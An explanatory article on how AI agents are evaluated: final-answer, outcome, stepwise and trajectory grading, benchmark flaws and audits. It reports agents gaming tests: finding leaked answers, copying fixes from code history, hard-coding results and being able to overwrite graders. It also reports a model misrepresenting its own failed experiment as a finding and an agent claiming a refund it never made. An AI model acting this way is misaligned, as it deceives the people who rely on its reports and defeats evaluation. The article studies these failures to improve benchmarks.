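# Evaluating agentic AI systems: final-response, stepwise, trajectory and gym-style methods and their costs

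## What an agent evaluation consists of

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by looking things up, calling other programs or changing records. It can work over many turns until it reaches a goal or stops. Agent evaluation measures how well such a system does its work. Developers use it to decide whether a new version is fit to release, and researchers use it to compare models and designs.

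Agent terminology is not yet settled. The glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) began with a researcher's complaint that colleagues at a large machine-learning conference had given many conflicting explanations of "harness" and "scaffold". Two teams can both report an agent's success rate but measure quite different things.

### The agent and its loop

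The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text. On its own, it keeps no memory between calls and cannot carry out actions. It can only output a request for a tool to run. According to LangChain's *Application-specific evaluation approaches*, this request consists of the tool's name and the arguments to pass to it.

The harness is the code that acts on the request. It sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far, runs whichever tool the model names, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. It repeats this cycle until the model replies without naming a tool, then passes that reply to the user. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop, but acknowledges that in many products "harness" means everything except the model. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent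 Harness* (2026) also uses the broad sense, which is more convenient for testing because the two layers nearly always come together.

An agent's short-term memory is the text in the model's context during one run: earlier messages, tool results and the model's own reasoning. Long-term memory is kept in external storage, and the harness fetches pieces of it when they seem relevant.

A test of an agent is therefore a test of a model and a harness together, and the score can depend heavily on things other than the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. It scored 95% after staff fixed faults in the tasks and the grading and moved the model to a less restrictive harness. Because they made these changes together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the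 harness. Researchers who want to compare only models keep the rest of the setup the same. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), for example, uses one harness and one set of tools for every model across 191 long tasks.

### An airline refund

For example, a customer might ask an airline's customer-service agent to cancel a booking and refund the money. The agent has tools that access the airline's database and a written policy that specifies which fares qualify for a refund and forbids opening a booking before verifying the customer's identity. A correct run makes five calls in this order: verify identity, get booking, check policy, cancel, refund. The agent then tells the customer what happened. The five calls form the reference trajectory, a path that someone wrote in advance as a correct way to do the job.

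The case is invented but closely resembles the airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark (a published set of tasks with a scoring rule) in which a second language model simulates the customer.

To test a single chatbot answer, an evaluator needs a prompt, a response and a way to score the response. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares this to examining an engine, and agent evaluation to testing the whole car under various driving conditions. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out that an agent can change its environment. Once an agent has cancelled a booking, for example, every later call reads a database in which that booking is cancelled. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation* (ICLR Blogposts) describes the move to agent evaluation as a shift from output to outcome, where an agent is judged on whether it booked the flight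 rather than on whether it wrote plausible text about one.

Errors also carry forward. Suppose the agent mistypes the reference number and opens another customer's booking. The policy check, cancellation and refund may each be reasonable given the information the agent has, but it still cancels the holiday of someone who never contacted it. The same agent can also behave differently each time it handles the same request. Mohammadi and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software testing, which deals with deterministic behaviour. Evaluators therefore usually run each task several times.

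### The parts of a test

Anthropic defines a task as a single test case with specified inputs and success criteria. In the airline case, the inputs are the customer's request, the policy and a database with a booking in it, and the success criteria might be a cancelled booking and a correct refund.

Sound criteria are hard to write. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic suggests that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on whether a run passed. Many published tasks would not meet this standard. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline set lists known problems in 24 of its 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions in the policy. Even careful authors cannot foresee every solution. On a flight-booking task from τ-bench's successor, Opus 4.5 failed the test as written because it found a loophole in the policy that served the user better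 than the expected solution.

A trial, or rollout, is one attempt at a task. The trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, is the ordered record of that attempt's messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning. It is useful to distinguish the attempt from its record because a grader can only use what was saved, though some writers, including Hugging Face, use "rollout" and "trajectory" interchangeably.

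The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. In Anthropic's example, an agent finishes by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

A grader is the code, model or person that turns some part of a trial into a score, and one task can have several. The evaluation harness is the system that runs the whole test. It is separate from the agent's own harness, which is part of what is being tested. Material from AI Engineer's 2026 World's Fair describes one trial in Harbor, a framework for running agents in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. The evaluation harness starts the task's sandbox and gives the agent access to it. It runs the agent until a time limit or another stopping condition is reached, and records the trajectory. It then passes the sandbox's final state to a verifier (Harbor's term for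 a grader), shuts down the sandbox and stores the score.

### The trajectory written out

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, give a compact notation, and their illustration happens to be an airline agent too. A run is a chain of actions $A$, observations $O$ and environment states $E$. An action can be a tool call or a message. An observation is whatever comes back, from a tool or from the customer. The state has two parts: the log of everything exchanged so far, which the agent can see in full, and the database, of which the agent sees only what its tools return. From the task $E_0$ and the customer's first message $O_0$, each turn $i$ goes as follows:

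$$A_i \sim P_{\pi,\mathcal{T}}(\cdot \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}), \qquad E_i = h(E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}, A_i), \qquad O_i \sim P(\cdot \mid A_i, E_i)$$

The model $\pi$, equipped with the tools $\mathcal{T}$, draws an action from a probability distribution that depends on the state and the latest observation. A fixed rule $h$ then extends the log and updates the database, and the environment returns a new observation. When the airline agent makes its fourth call, $h$ marks the booking as cancelled, and $O_4$ is the confirmation that the tool returns.

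The formula shows both difficulties described above. Each action is a random draw, so two trials of the same task can diverge at any turn. Each draw also depends on a state shaped by earlier actions, so an early mistake can affect every action after it.

*AgentRewardBench* (2025), a study of how well language models grade web agents, uses a simpler sequence of alternating observations and actions, which pairs each action with the agent's reasoning and ends with a final observation. It leaves out the hidden state. Most stored trajectories also omit it, because they record only what passed between the agent and its environment. A grader with the complete record of the airline run has read a tool's confirmation of the refund but has not checked that the refund was made.

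With the closing message as the sixth action, the main methods read these parts of the run:

| Method | What the grader reads | In the airline run |
|---|---|---|
| Final-response evaluation | The last message, $A_6$ | Does the customer get a clear and correct account? |
| Outcome evaluation | The database part of the last state, $E_6$ | Does the database show a cancelled booking and the right refund? |
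| Stepwise evaluation | Each action $A_i$, with the log up to that point | Does the cancel call name the right booking? |
| Trajectory evaluation | The whole sequence from $O_0$ to $A_6$ | Does the identity check come before the call that opens the booking? |

If the agent opens the booking before verifying identity but does everything else correctly, the final message and the database can be the same as after a run that followed the correct order. Only a grader that examines the individual steps or the trajectory could detect the breach.

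### Where the classification comes from

The division into final-response, stepwise and trajectory evaluation is now common. The usual reference for it is *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in 2025. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes that first version as covering basic capabilities, domain-specific benchmarks, generalist agents and evaluation frameworks. The revision for ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, also compares benchmarks' data, environments, interfaces, metrics and attention to safety, which it finds inadequate.

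LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, used the three headings in its tutorial *Evaluate an agent* before the survey came out. Yehudai and colleagues used them to examine the platforms on which developers test their agents. In their account, final-response evaluation typically has a language model score the reply for qualities such as faithfulness or politeness. Stepwise evaluation scores single model outputs, tool calls and routing decisions. Trajectory evaluation either compares the agent's path with a reference or has a language model assess it without one. Of the eight platforms they compared, seven support stepwise assessment and three support trajectory assessment.

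This scheme has no separate category for outcome evaluation. Yehudai and colleagues cover it elsewhere in their survey, as a kind of benchmark metric. LangChain treats whether the agent got the job done as part of final-response evaluation, and suggests that a language model can often judge this from the text of the reply. That is reasonable when the job was to answer a question, but much less so when it was to issue a refund, because the agent may report a refund that isn't recorded in the database. For tasks like this, benchmarks such as τ-bench compare the final state of the database with a correct one.

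### What is graded, who grades, and where the agent runs

The table covers only what the grader reads. Whoever designs the evaluation must also choose the grader and where the agent runs, and people often confuse these decisions. An LLM judge is a language model used as a grader, and it can read the last message, a single step or the whole trajectory. "LLM-judge evaluation" is therefore not an alternative to trajectory evaluation, though people sometimes speak as if it were. Mohammadi and colleagues similarly organise their survey along two axes, what to evaluate and how to evaluate it.

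Graders can be code, LLM judges or people. Code can match strings, run tests or query a database. It is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it tends to reject valid answers that its author did not expect. LLM judges can grade free text, but their scores can vary between runs and need checking against human judgement, which is slow and fairly expensive to collect. In *AgentRewardBench*, six experts reviewed web agents' trajectories for success, side effects and repetition, and the researchers then compared LLM judges' verdicts with the experts'.

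A single task can combine several kinds of grader. Anthropic describes a test in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. An LLM judge scores the agent's empathy and clarity. Code checks that the ticket is marked as resolved, that the refund is processed, and that the agent made the calls to verify identity, issue the refund and send a confirmation. The run may take at most ten turns. The team can require the agent to pass every grader, or it can weight the scores and set a threshold for the total.

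The cheapest setting for running an agent is recorded data. In Mind2Web, a benchmark made from saved web pages, the agent predicts the next action, and a wrong click has no consequences. A simulation responds to the agent's actions. WebArena, for example, consists of working websites in a sandbox, where a wrong click leads to the wrong page. In live use, the agent serves real customers.

Some combinations of these choices are impossible. A test on a recording that the agent's actions cannot change produces no outcome to grade. Live traffic has no reference answers, according to LangChain's *Evaluation concepts*, so it needs graders that work without them. The word "offline" also has two meanings. LangChain uses it for testing on a prepared dataset, whereas Yehudai and colleagues use it for recordings such as Mind2Web. A simulated airline with fifty prepared requests is offline in LangChain's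 sense, even though the agent can change everything in it.

### Environments and comparisons

Lists of evaluation methods often include gym-style environments and A/B comparisons alongside the four in the table. These two serve different purposes, and an evaluator can combine either with any of the four.

A gym-style environment is where the agent runs. The name comes from OpenAI Gym (2016), a toolkit for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The environment starts from a known state, accepts an action, changes its state and returns an observation. For the airline, it would be a copy of the booking system that the evaluation harness restores before every trial. The environment may also return a reward, but someone has to write the rule that determines it. Like any other grader, that rule grades a message, a state, a step or a path. Hugging Face's *Evaluating agents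 with Inspect AI* combines two tools. OpenEnv supplies the environment, including functions for resetting, stepping and rewarding, while Inspect AI, from what is now the UK AI Security Institute, supplies the datasets, scorers and logs.

An A/B comparison tests which of two versions does better. In the survey by Yehudai and colleagues, it means comparing the inputs, outputs and metrics of different runs side by side. Anthropic uses the term for splitting real users between two versions and tracking results such as retention and task completion, which can take days or weeks and reveals little about why one version did better. The comparison usually uses a score from one of the other methods. The exception is pairwise grading, where a judge picks the better of two outputs without scoring either. The evaluator must still decide whether to show the judge two closing messages or two full trajectories.

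Suppose the airline wants to know whether a new prompt makes its agent verify identity more reliably. It could run the old and new versions through the same simulated bookings, use code to check the order of the calls in every trajectory, and compare how often each version gets the order right. If it checked only the database, both versions might score perfectly even if they often opened bookings without verifying the customer's identity.

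## Grading the final answer or the final state

Grading the final state of the airline's database can miss an identity check made too late, but it will catch an agent that never cancels the booking. Suppose the cancel call fails with an error, and the agent still writes, "Your flight is cancelled and your refund is on its way." A final-response grader will probably pass this message because it is clear and polite and covers what the customer asked for. An outcome grader will find the booking still active and fail the run.

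The final state can also be correct when the reply is wrong. An agent might cancel the flight, refund the right amount, and then tell the customer that the fare was non-refundable. The database is correct, but the customer believes the money is lost. A test of a customer-service agent therefore needs to check both the state and the message. When a task only asks for information, the environment doesn't have to change, so there is only the reply to grade.

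### Three ways to check the end of a run

GAIA is a benchmark that tests general assistants with questions that require both web search and reasoning. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes GAIA's grading method as answer matching. A program extracts the answer from the agent's output and compares it with a stored correct answer.

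Comparing a reply with the stored answer can produce wrong grades. If the stored answer is "412", a strict comparison rejects "412 dollars". A looser one that only looks for "412" in the reply also accepts "the refund is not 412" and a reply that lists every number up to a thousand. Zhu and colleagues recommend stating the required format in the task, allowing for equivalent wording and negation, and choosing answers that an agent cannot easily guess or list. Conflicting format instructions can also distort scores. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tells agents to return a blank reply if they cannot find the answer. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran it with a harness whose instructions differed, and some models explained why they were abstaining. These explanations counted as answers and lowered the models' scores.

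For tasks that change records, a grader can compare the final database with a target. The paper that introduced the airline benchmark, *τ-bench* (2024), describes the procedure:

1. The task's author writes instructions for the simulated customer and lists the database changes that a correct agent would make. The author can also list facts that the agent must tell the customer.
2. The agent talks to the customer and calls tools. It can look things up in any order.
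3. When the conversation ends, a program checks the database against the target and searches the agent's messages for the required facts.

If $s_{\text{end}}$ is the final database, $s^{*}$ the target, and $o_1, \dots, o_m$ the required facts, the score is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[s_{\text{end}} = s^{*}] \times \prod_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[o_j \text{ appears in the agent's messages}]$$

τ-bench scores each condition 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not, and one failure makes the whole score 0. In one retail task, the agent has to return a particular item, refund a particular card, make no other change to the database, and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. τ-bench therefore adds a small check of the agent's messages to its outcome check.

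SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, grades code with unit tests, short programs that check whether software behaves correctly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the design. Each task comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or change request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests.

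The evaluation harness then runs two sets of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass on the original code and should still pass afterwards, so they can catch a fix that breaks an existing feature. The agent succeeds only if every test in both sets passes.

### The case for looking only at the end

A customer who wants a refund cares whether the money arrives, and usually has no interest in which tools the agent called. That is the intuition behind grading only the end of a run. As an argument, it needs three premises:

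1. The check captures everything that people want from the task.
2. Any harmful side effect shows up in what the grader checks.
3. The agent did not succeed by luck or by a shortcut that would not work outside the test.

If all three premises hold, examining the steps adds little, because a good final result means the agent did the job and would probably do it again. How well the premises hold varies widely between benchmarks.

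### Whether the check matches what people want

The most direct evidence on this comes from *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for three of the SWE-bench projects, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones. Even after METR scaled its results to that baseline, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Based on the maintainers' decisions, the agents' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score.

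Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which unit tests do not measure. Others did not fix the problem, although the tests are meant to check this. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the agents because they had one attempt, without the chance a human contributor normally has to respond to a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

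The research group Epoch AI has hand-graded work that has no simple automatic check. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A check only for whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have passed this work.

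*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published by Epoch in November 2026, found that none of the six newer models it tested met the employee standard. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But when the office tasks were graded by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. The index and the office tasks cover different kinds of work, so the grading method may not explain the whole difference. METR's comparison better isolates the effect of the grading method, because the maintainers and the tests judged the same patches.

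A check can also include requirements that are missing from the task instructions. Anthropic describes an example from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on technical tasks at the command line. If the instructions call for a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests accept it in only one location, a competent agent can fail by saving it somewhere else.

OpenAI found many faults of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that it had selected in 2024 with the help of software engineers. It later audited 138 of them, with at least six engineers reviewing each. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests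 covered features that the task description did not mention. One of these tasks describes a single issue, but its tests cover all three issues that the original developers fixed at once.

Claude Opus 4.5's flight booking through a policy loophole is a similar case. It "failed" because the test accepted only the outcome its author had in mind. The airline might not have agreed that the agent's solution was better, and checking the result against a target database can't determine whose interests the test should reflect.

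### Side effects outside the check

τ-bench is fairly strong here because it compares the database as a whole. An agent that cancels the right booking and also changes a stranger's seat will fail. AppWorld, in which agents operate simulated apps, has tests for unintended changes as well as for completion of the task, according to a comparison of benchmarks in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). Zhu and colleagues recommend this for any test that compares states: the grader should also look at the parts of the environment that the agent had no reason to touch.

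SWE-bench relies on its pass-to-pass tests to detect whether a patch breaks existing behaviour, so it can miss damage to behaviour those tests don't cover. Maintainers in METR's study rejected some passing patches because the patches broke other code in the project.

Some actions don't change the state, such as checking identity too late or reading one passenger's details to another. To catch them, the grader needs a record of what the agent looked up and said.

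### Luck and shortcuts

Some of τ-bench's simulated customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the target database matches the starting one. Zhu and colleagues noticed that an agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. If the grader had also required an explanation of the refusal, the empty replies would have failed.

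Capable agents find less obvious shortcuts. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of agent runs for suspicious behaviour, then checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand. On AssistantBench, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers online, either in the published dataset or in a research paper. These runs got the same credit as runs that did the required work, and the search may have missed more. Other agents guessed from common patterns instead of doing the required search. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, agents sometimes wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests.

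Scoring only the final answer can also penalise caution. AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, followed it so strictly that they left questions blank even when they had found the right information, which lowered their accuracy.

For coding benchmarks, the shortcut may come from the model's training data. The SWE-bench projects are public, and AI developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that each could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem statement for some tasks. In a separate run, GPT-5.2 worked on a task whose tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue did not explicitly ask for. In its visible reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter.

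An agent may also find the answer while it works. A code repository normally stores its whole history, which can include the developers' eventual fix if the test is set up carelessly. When Epoch AI runs the benchmark, it deletes all history after the issue and blocks internet access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

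### What audits of benchmarks found

Zhu and colleagues turned problems like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two requirements. Outcome validity means that a positive result shows the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified lacks outcome validity when a wrong patch passes the tests. τ-bench lacks task validity when an agent that knows nothing about airline tickets passes by staying silent.

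They applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The size of the resulting error varied enormously:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | Doing nothing passes the impossible requests | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (paid software jobs) | An agent can overwrite the tests that grade it | Up to 100% with no task solved |
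| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests vary the input numbers but not their shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (web navigation) | Grading ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed after the authors wrote the checks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are worst cases. They give the score an agent could get by exploiting the fault, not how much agents had gained from it in practice. For KernelBench and OSWorld, Zhu and colleagues re-examined the work of real systems.

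They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. For one type of attack, the grader searched the database log for a command called SLEEP. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query, even if the command never ran. The repairs removed a 33-point overestimate of agents' performance.

SWE-bench Verified has had unusually close scrutiny, and opinions of it have worsened. Epoch AI once estimated its error rate at 5–10%, which it called relatively low. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect patches. Because the leading systems have similar scores, this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

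In February 2026, OpenAI reported that 59.4% of the 138 tasks in its audit had serious flaws. It had audited only tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, so this figure does not describe the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no agent could pass those tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. A model from Anthropic has since scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least about fifty of them. It may have remembered the original fixes, as OpenAI's evidence suggests, or it may have been good at working out what the tests required. The reviewers may also have judged some tasks too harshly.

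OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a human check found 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a panel of engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lenient that they let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered lenient tests the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

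Epoch began publishing reviews of benchmarks in October 2026 (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and its page on SWE-bench Verified now labels that benchmark "Flawed". Two weeks after Stewart's announcement, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported Epoch's verdicts on four more benchmarks, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Epoch could not judge another four because too little information about them was public.

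### Why evaluators still grade the end

Despite these faults, outcome checks are hard to replace because they accept solutions reached by methods nobody foresaw. A τ-bench agent can ask its questions in any order and look up whatever it needs. A grader that required one sequence of calls would fail an agent that found a quicker way. The Opus 4.5 case shows the limit of this flexibility, because the test accepted only one end state. Zhu and colleagues recommend accepting every end state that counts as success. Specifying them all is practical for a refund but much harder for a research report.

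Outcome checks are also easy to repeat. OpenAI's 64 attempts at each of 500 tasks would produce 32,000 results. Unit tests can grade these without further human work, whereas METR and Epoch needed an expert to read each piece of work. Most of the human effort goes into building the test. *Every Benchmark is Broken*, by jonathanpgabor, reports that Terminal-Bench 2's creators spent an average of three hours reviewing each task.

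A flawed check can still help compare agents if its faults affect all of them about equally. METR accepts this use of benchmarks and objects only to taking a 60% score to mean that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues. Leaked answers damage comparisons more because they help some agents and not others.

Kapoor and colleagues found such a leak in their own work when they tested models on τ-bench's airline tasks. The harness they used, from the benchmark's official repository, gives the model a few worked examples, and some of those were tasks from the benchmark itself. The researchers discovered this only when they searched the logs, after they had finished and paid for the runs, and they had to discard the results.

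## Grading each step

Stepwise evaluation grades an agent's actions one at a time. A step is usually one tool call or one message, along with any visible reasoning that led to it. Grading each step can identify which call went wrong when the airline agent fails to issue the refund, whereas an outcome check can show only that the refund was never issued.

### Checking a tool call

A grader can ask four questions about a tool call. Did the agent need to make a call at all? Did it choose the right tool? Were the arguments valid? Did it use the result correctly? Function-calling benchmarks test some of these skills in isolation, whereas a stepwise grader examines the calls an agent made during a full run. In the airline example, the correct tools are the five in the left-hand column:

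| Call | Why the agent needs it | Valid arguments | Correct use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | The policy requires it before the agent opens a booking | The personal details the customer gave | Continue only if the details match |
| Get booking | The agent needs to know the fare and the passenger's name | The customer's booking reference | Make sure the booking belongs to this customer |
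| Check policy | Only some fares qualify for a refund | The fare type in the booking | Go ahead only if the fare qualifies |
| Cancel | The customer asked for it | The reference of the booking the agent just checked | Move on to the refund only if the cancellation worked |
| Refund | The customer asked for it and the fare qualifies | The amount paid and the original payment card | Report a refund only if the tool confirms it |

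Code can do many of these checks, such as whether the tool exists and whether the reference matches the one the customer gave. An LLM judge or a person often has to decide whether the agent needed a call or understood the policy. To check the last column, the grader usually has to look at the next step too. If the policy tool reports that a fare is non-refundable and the agent refunds it anyway, the policy call was fine and the refund call was wrong.

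*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) lists agent errors in detail, including choosing the wrong tool, formatting a call badly, misreading or inventing a tool's output, and repeating calls needlessly. Its annotators found 841 errors in 148 recorded runs. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the total, and the annotators rated about 44% of those as low impact. A count of failed checks is therefore a poor measure of how badly a run went.

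### Comparing steps with a recording

One way to grade steps is to compare them with a recording of someone doing the task correctly. For example, Yehudai and colleagues say the Mind2Web benchmark compares the agent's predicted operations, such as clicking a button or typing into a box, with the correct ones.

The score can understate a serious mistake, because a wrong action in a recording has no consequences. Suppose the airline agent enters the wrong booking reference at the second of five calls. The grader marks that step wrong, but the recording continues with the right booking, so the agent scores 80% if it gets the other four calls right. In a working system, it might have cancelled a stranger's flight. The test also can't show whether the agent would have noticed and corrected its mistake.

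Grading against a recording can also penalize a good agent. If the person in the recording looked up the booking by reference number, an agent that finds the same booking by customer name is marked wrong on that step.

### Scoring progress

A progress score avoids this problem by asking whether a step moved the agent towards its goal. Let $V(E)$ be the chance that the agent will complete the task from state $E$. The progress made by action $A_i$ is then

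$$\text{progress}_i = V(E_i) - V(E_{i-1})$$

Finding the right booking by an unexpected route gets full credit, and opening the wrong one gets a negative score. Nobody knows $V$, but an evaluator can estimate it by running the agent many times from the same state, train a model to predict it, or ask a judge the simpler question of whether the step helped. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) diagnoses failed runs by picking the step with the lowest reward as the likely cause.

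Progress scores can undervalue caution. Verifying the customer's identity doesn't bring the refund closer unless the software blocks later calls without it, even though the policy requires it. Progress scores can also undervalue checks on completed work. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop computers, generally doesn't count verification as progress. But Kapoor and colleagues analysed agent logs from three benchmarks and found that agents that took explicit steps to verify their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to be wary of treating every check as a wasted step.

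### Whether a step can be judged alone

Stepwise grading is appealing because, if a good run is a run of good steps, an evaluator can grade the run by grading its steps. This relies on three assumptions that each fail in fairly ordinary cases: a grader can recognise a good step from the step itself and what came before it, good steps add up to a good run, and a bad step spoils a run.

Suppose a customer has two bookings to Rome and asks the agent to cancel "my flight to Rome". The agent opens the earlier booking, but the customer meant the later one. The reference is valid, the booking belongs to the customer, and the fare is refundable, so the remaining calls all look correct even though they cancel the wrong trip. A very careful grader might object that the request was ambiguous, but only if it was shown the other booking.

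*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run in which an agent had to find two figures from a YouTube video and invented them instead. Human annotators identified four errors in the run. Checks on individual model and tool calls caught a badly formatted call and the invented figures. They missed the poor search for evidence and the agent's failure to adapt after repeated errors, because these were visible only across several steps. An assessment of the whole run caught both of these and the invented figures, but missed the formatting error.

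Useful steps that are missing from the reference trajectory are also hard to grade. Before cancelling anything, the agent could list all of the customer's bookings. A strict grader would mark this call as unnecessary because the reference trajectory doesn't include it, although it would have prevented the mistake with the two Rome flights. If the customer had only one booking, the same call would have found nothing useful. The grader has to decide whether to judge the call by what the agent knew when it made it or by what it found. The OSWorld-Pro instructions are based mainly on the result. Under them, a check can count as progress if it reveals a problem that changes the next action, so the same decision can get different scores depending on what the check finds.

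An agent may also repair its own mistakes. If the refund tool rejects an amount in the wrong format and the agent immediately corrects it, one step has failed but the customer still gets the money. Errors are common. Deshpande and colleagues found at least one in 144 of their 148 runs, although they had added constraints to the coding agent's instructions to provoke some. By default, Madvil and colleagues' framework fails a whole run if any part of it fails. Users can choose a more tolerant rule, such as failing the run only if the share of failed parts passes a threshold.

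### Why small error rates need not ruin long runs

A common argument about long tasks takes the opposite view of mistakes. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and the task has $n$ steps, its chance of success is $p^n$. At 95% per step over 20 steps, this gives

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

An agent that looks very reliable at each step would fail nearly two-thirds of its runs if errors were independent, equally likely at every step, and always fatal. The last condition is the least plausible for agents that can see error messages and try again.

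Suppose instead that the agent repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors before they do any damage. Its chance of success becomes

$$\bigl(1 - 0.05(1-r)\bigr)^{20}$$

If the agent repairs half its errors, it succeeds about 60% of the time, compared with about 82% if it repairs four-fifths. The success rate is therefore sensitive to recovery, although these figures don't include the extra steps that repairs take.

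In 1,634 transcripts from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents often recovered from mistakes. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, almost every completed run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent succeeded at the task. If every failed call had caused the run to fail, scores on these two benchmarks would have been close to zero. Across all three benchmarks, runs in which the agent repaired a mistake partway through were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed. The repairs may not explain all of that difference, because stronger agents and easier tasks could produce both more repairs and more successes.

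Errors still compound when the agent doesn't notice them or can't undo them. The airline agent can fix a badly formatted date with one extra call, but if it cancels the wrong booking, the customer may lose a seat. The rate of unrepaired errors is therefore more useful than the rate of all errors for predicting success on long tasks.

### OSWorld-Pro

OSWorld-Pro is one of the most detailed attempts to grade agents by their steps. It builds on OSWorld, where agents use a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse actions and typing, and programs check the files the agents produce. OSWorld gives an agent zero whether it fails at the beginning of a task or just before the end. Wang and colleagues wanted OSWorld-Pro to distinguish these cases.

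Wang and colleagues divided the 305 tasks in their benchmark into 2,814 subgoals, or about nine per task. For example, an agent might have to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, give the slide a title, and save the file under a new name. A language model drafted the subgoals, and people corrected them. The benchmark includes only tasks in which later subgoals depend on earlier ones. This makes progress easier to track but leaves out work whose parts an agent can do in any order.

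Each step in a recorded run gets four labels, in a fixed order:

1. **Targeted:** which subgoal, if any, the agent is working on.
2. **Feasible:** whether it is possible to complete that subgoal in this environment. A missing file or a software fault may prevent it.
3. **Progressed:** whether the step visibly advanced the subgoal.
4. **Completed:** whether this step was the first to achieve it fully.

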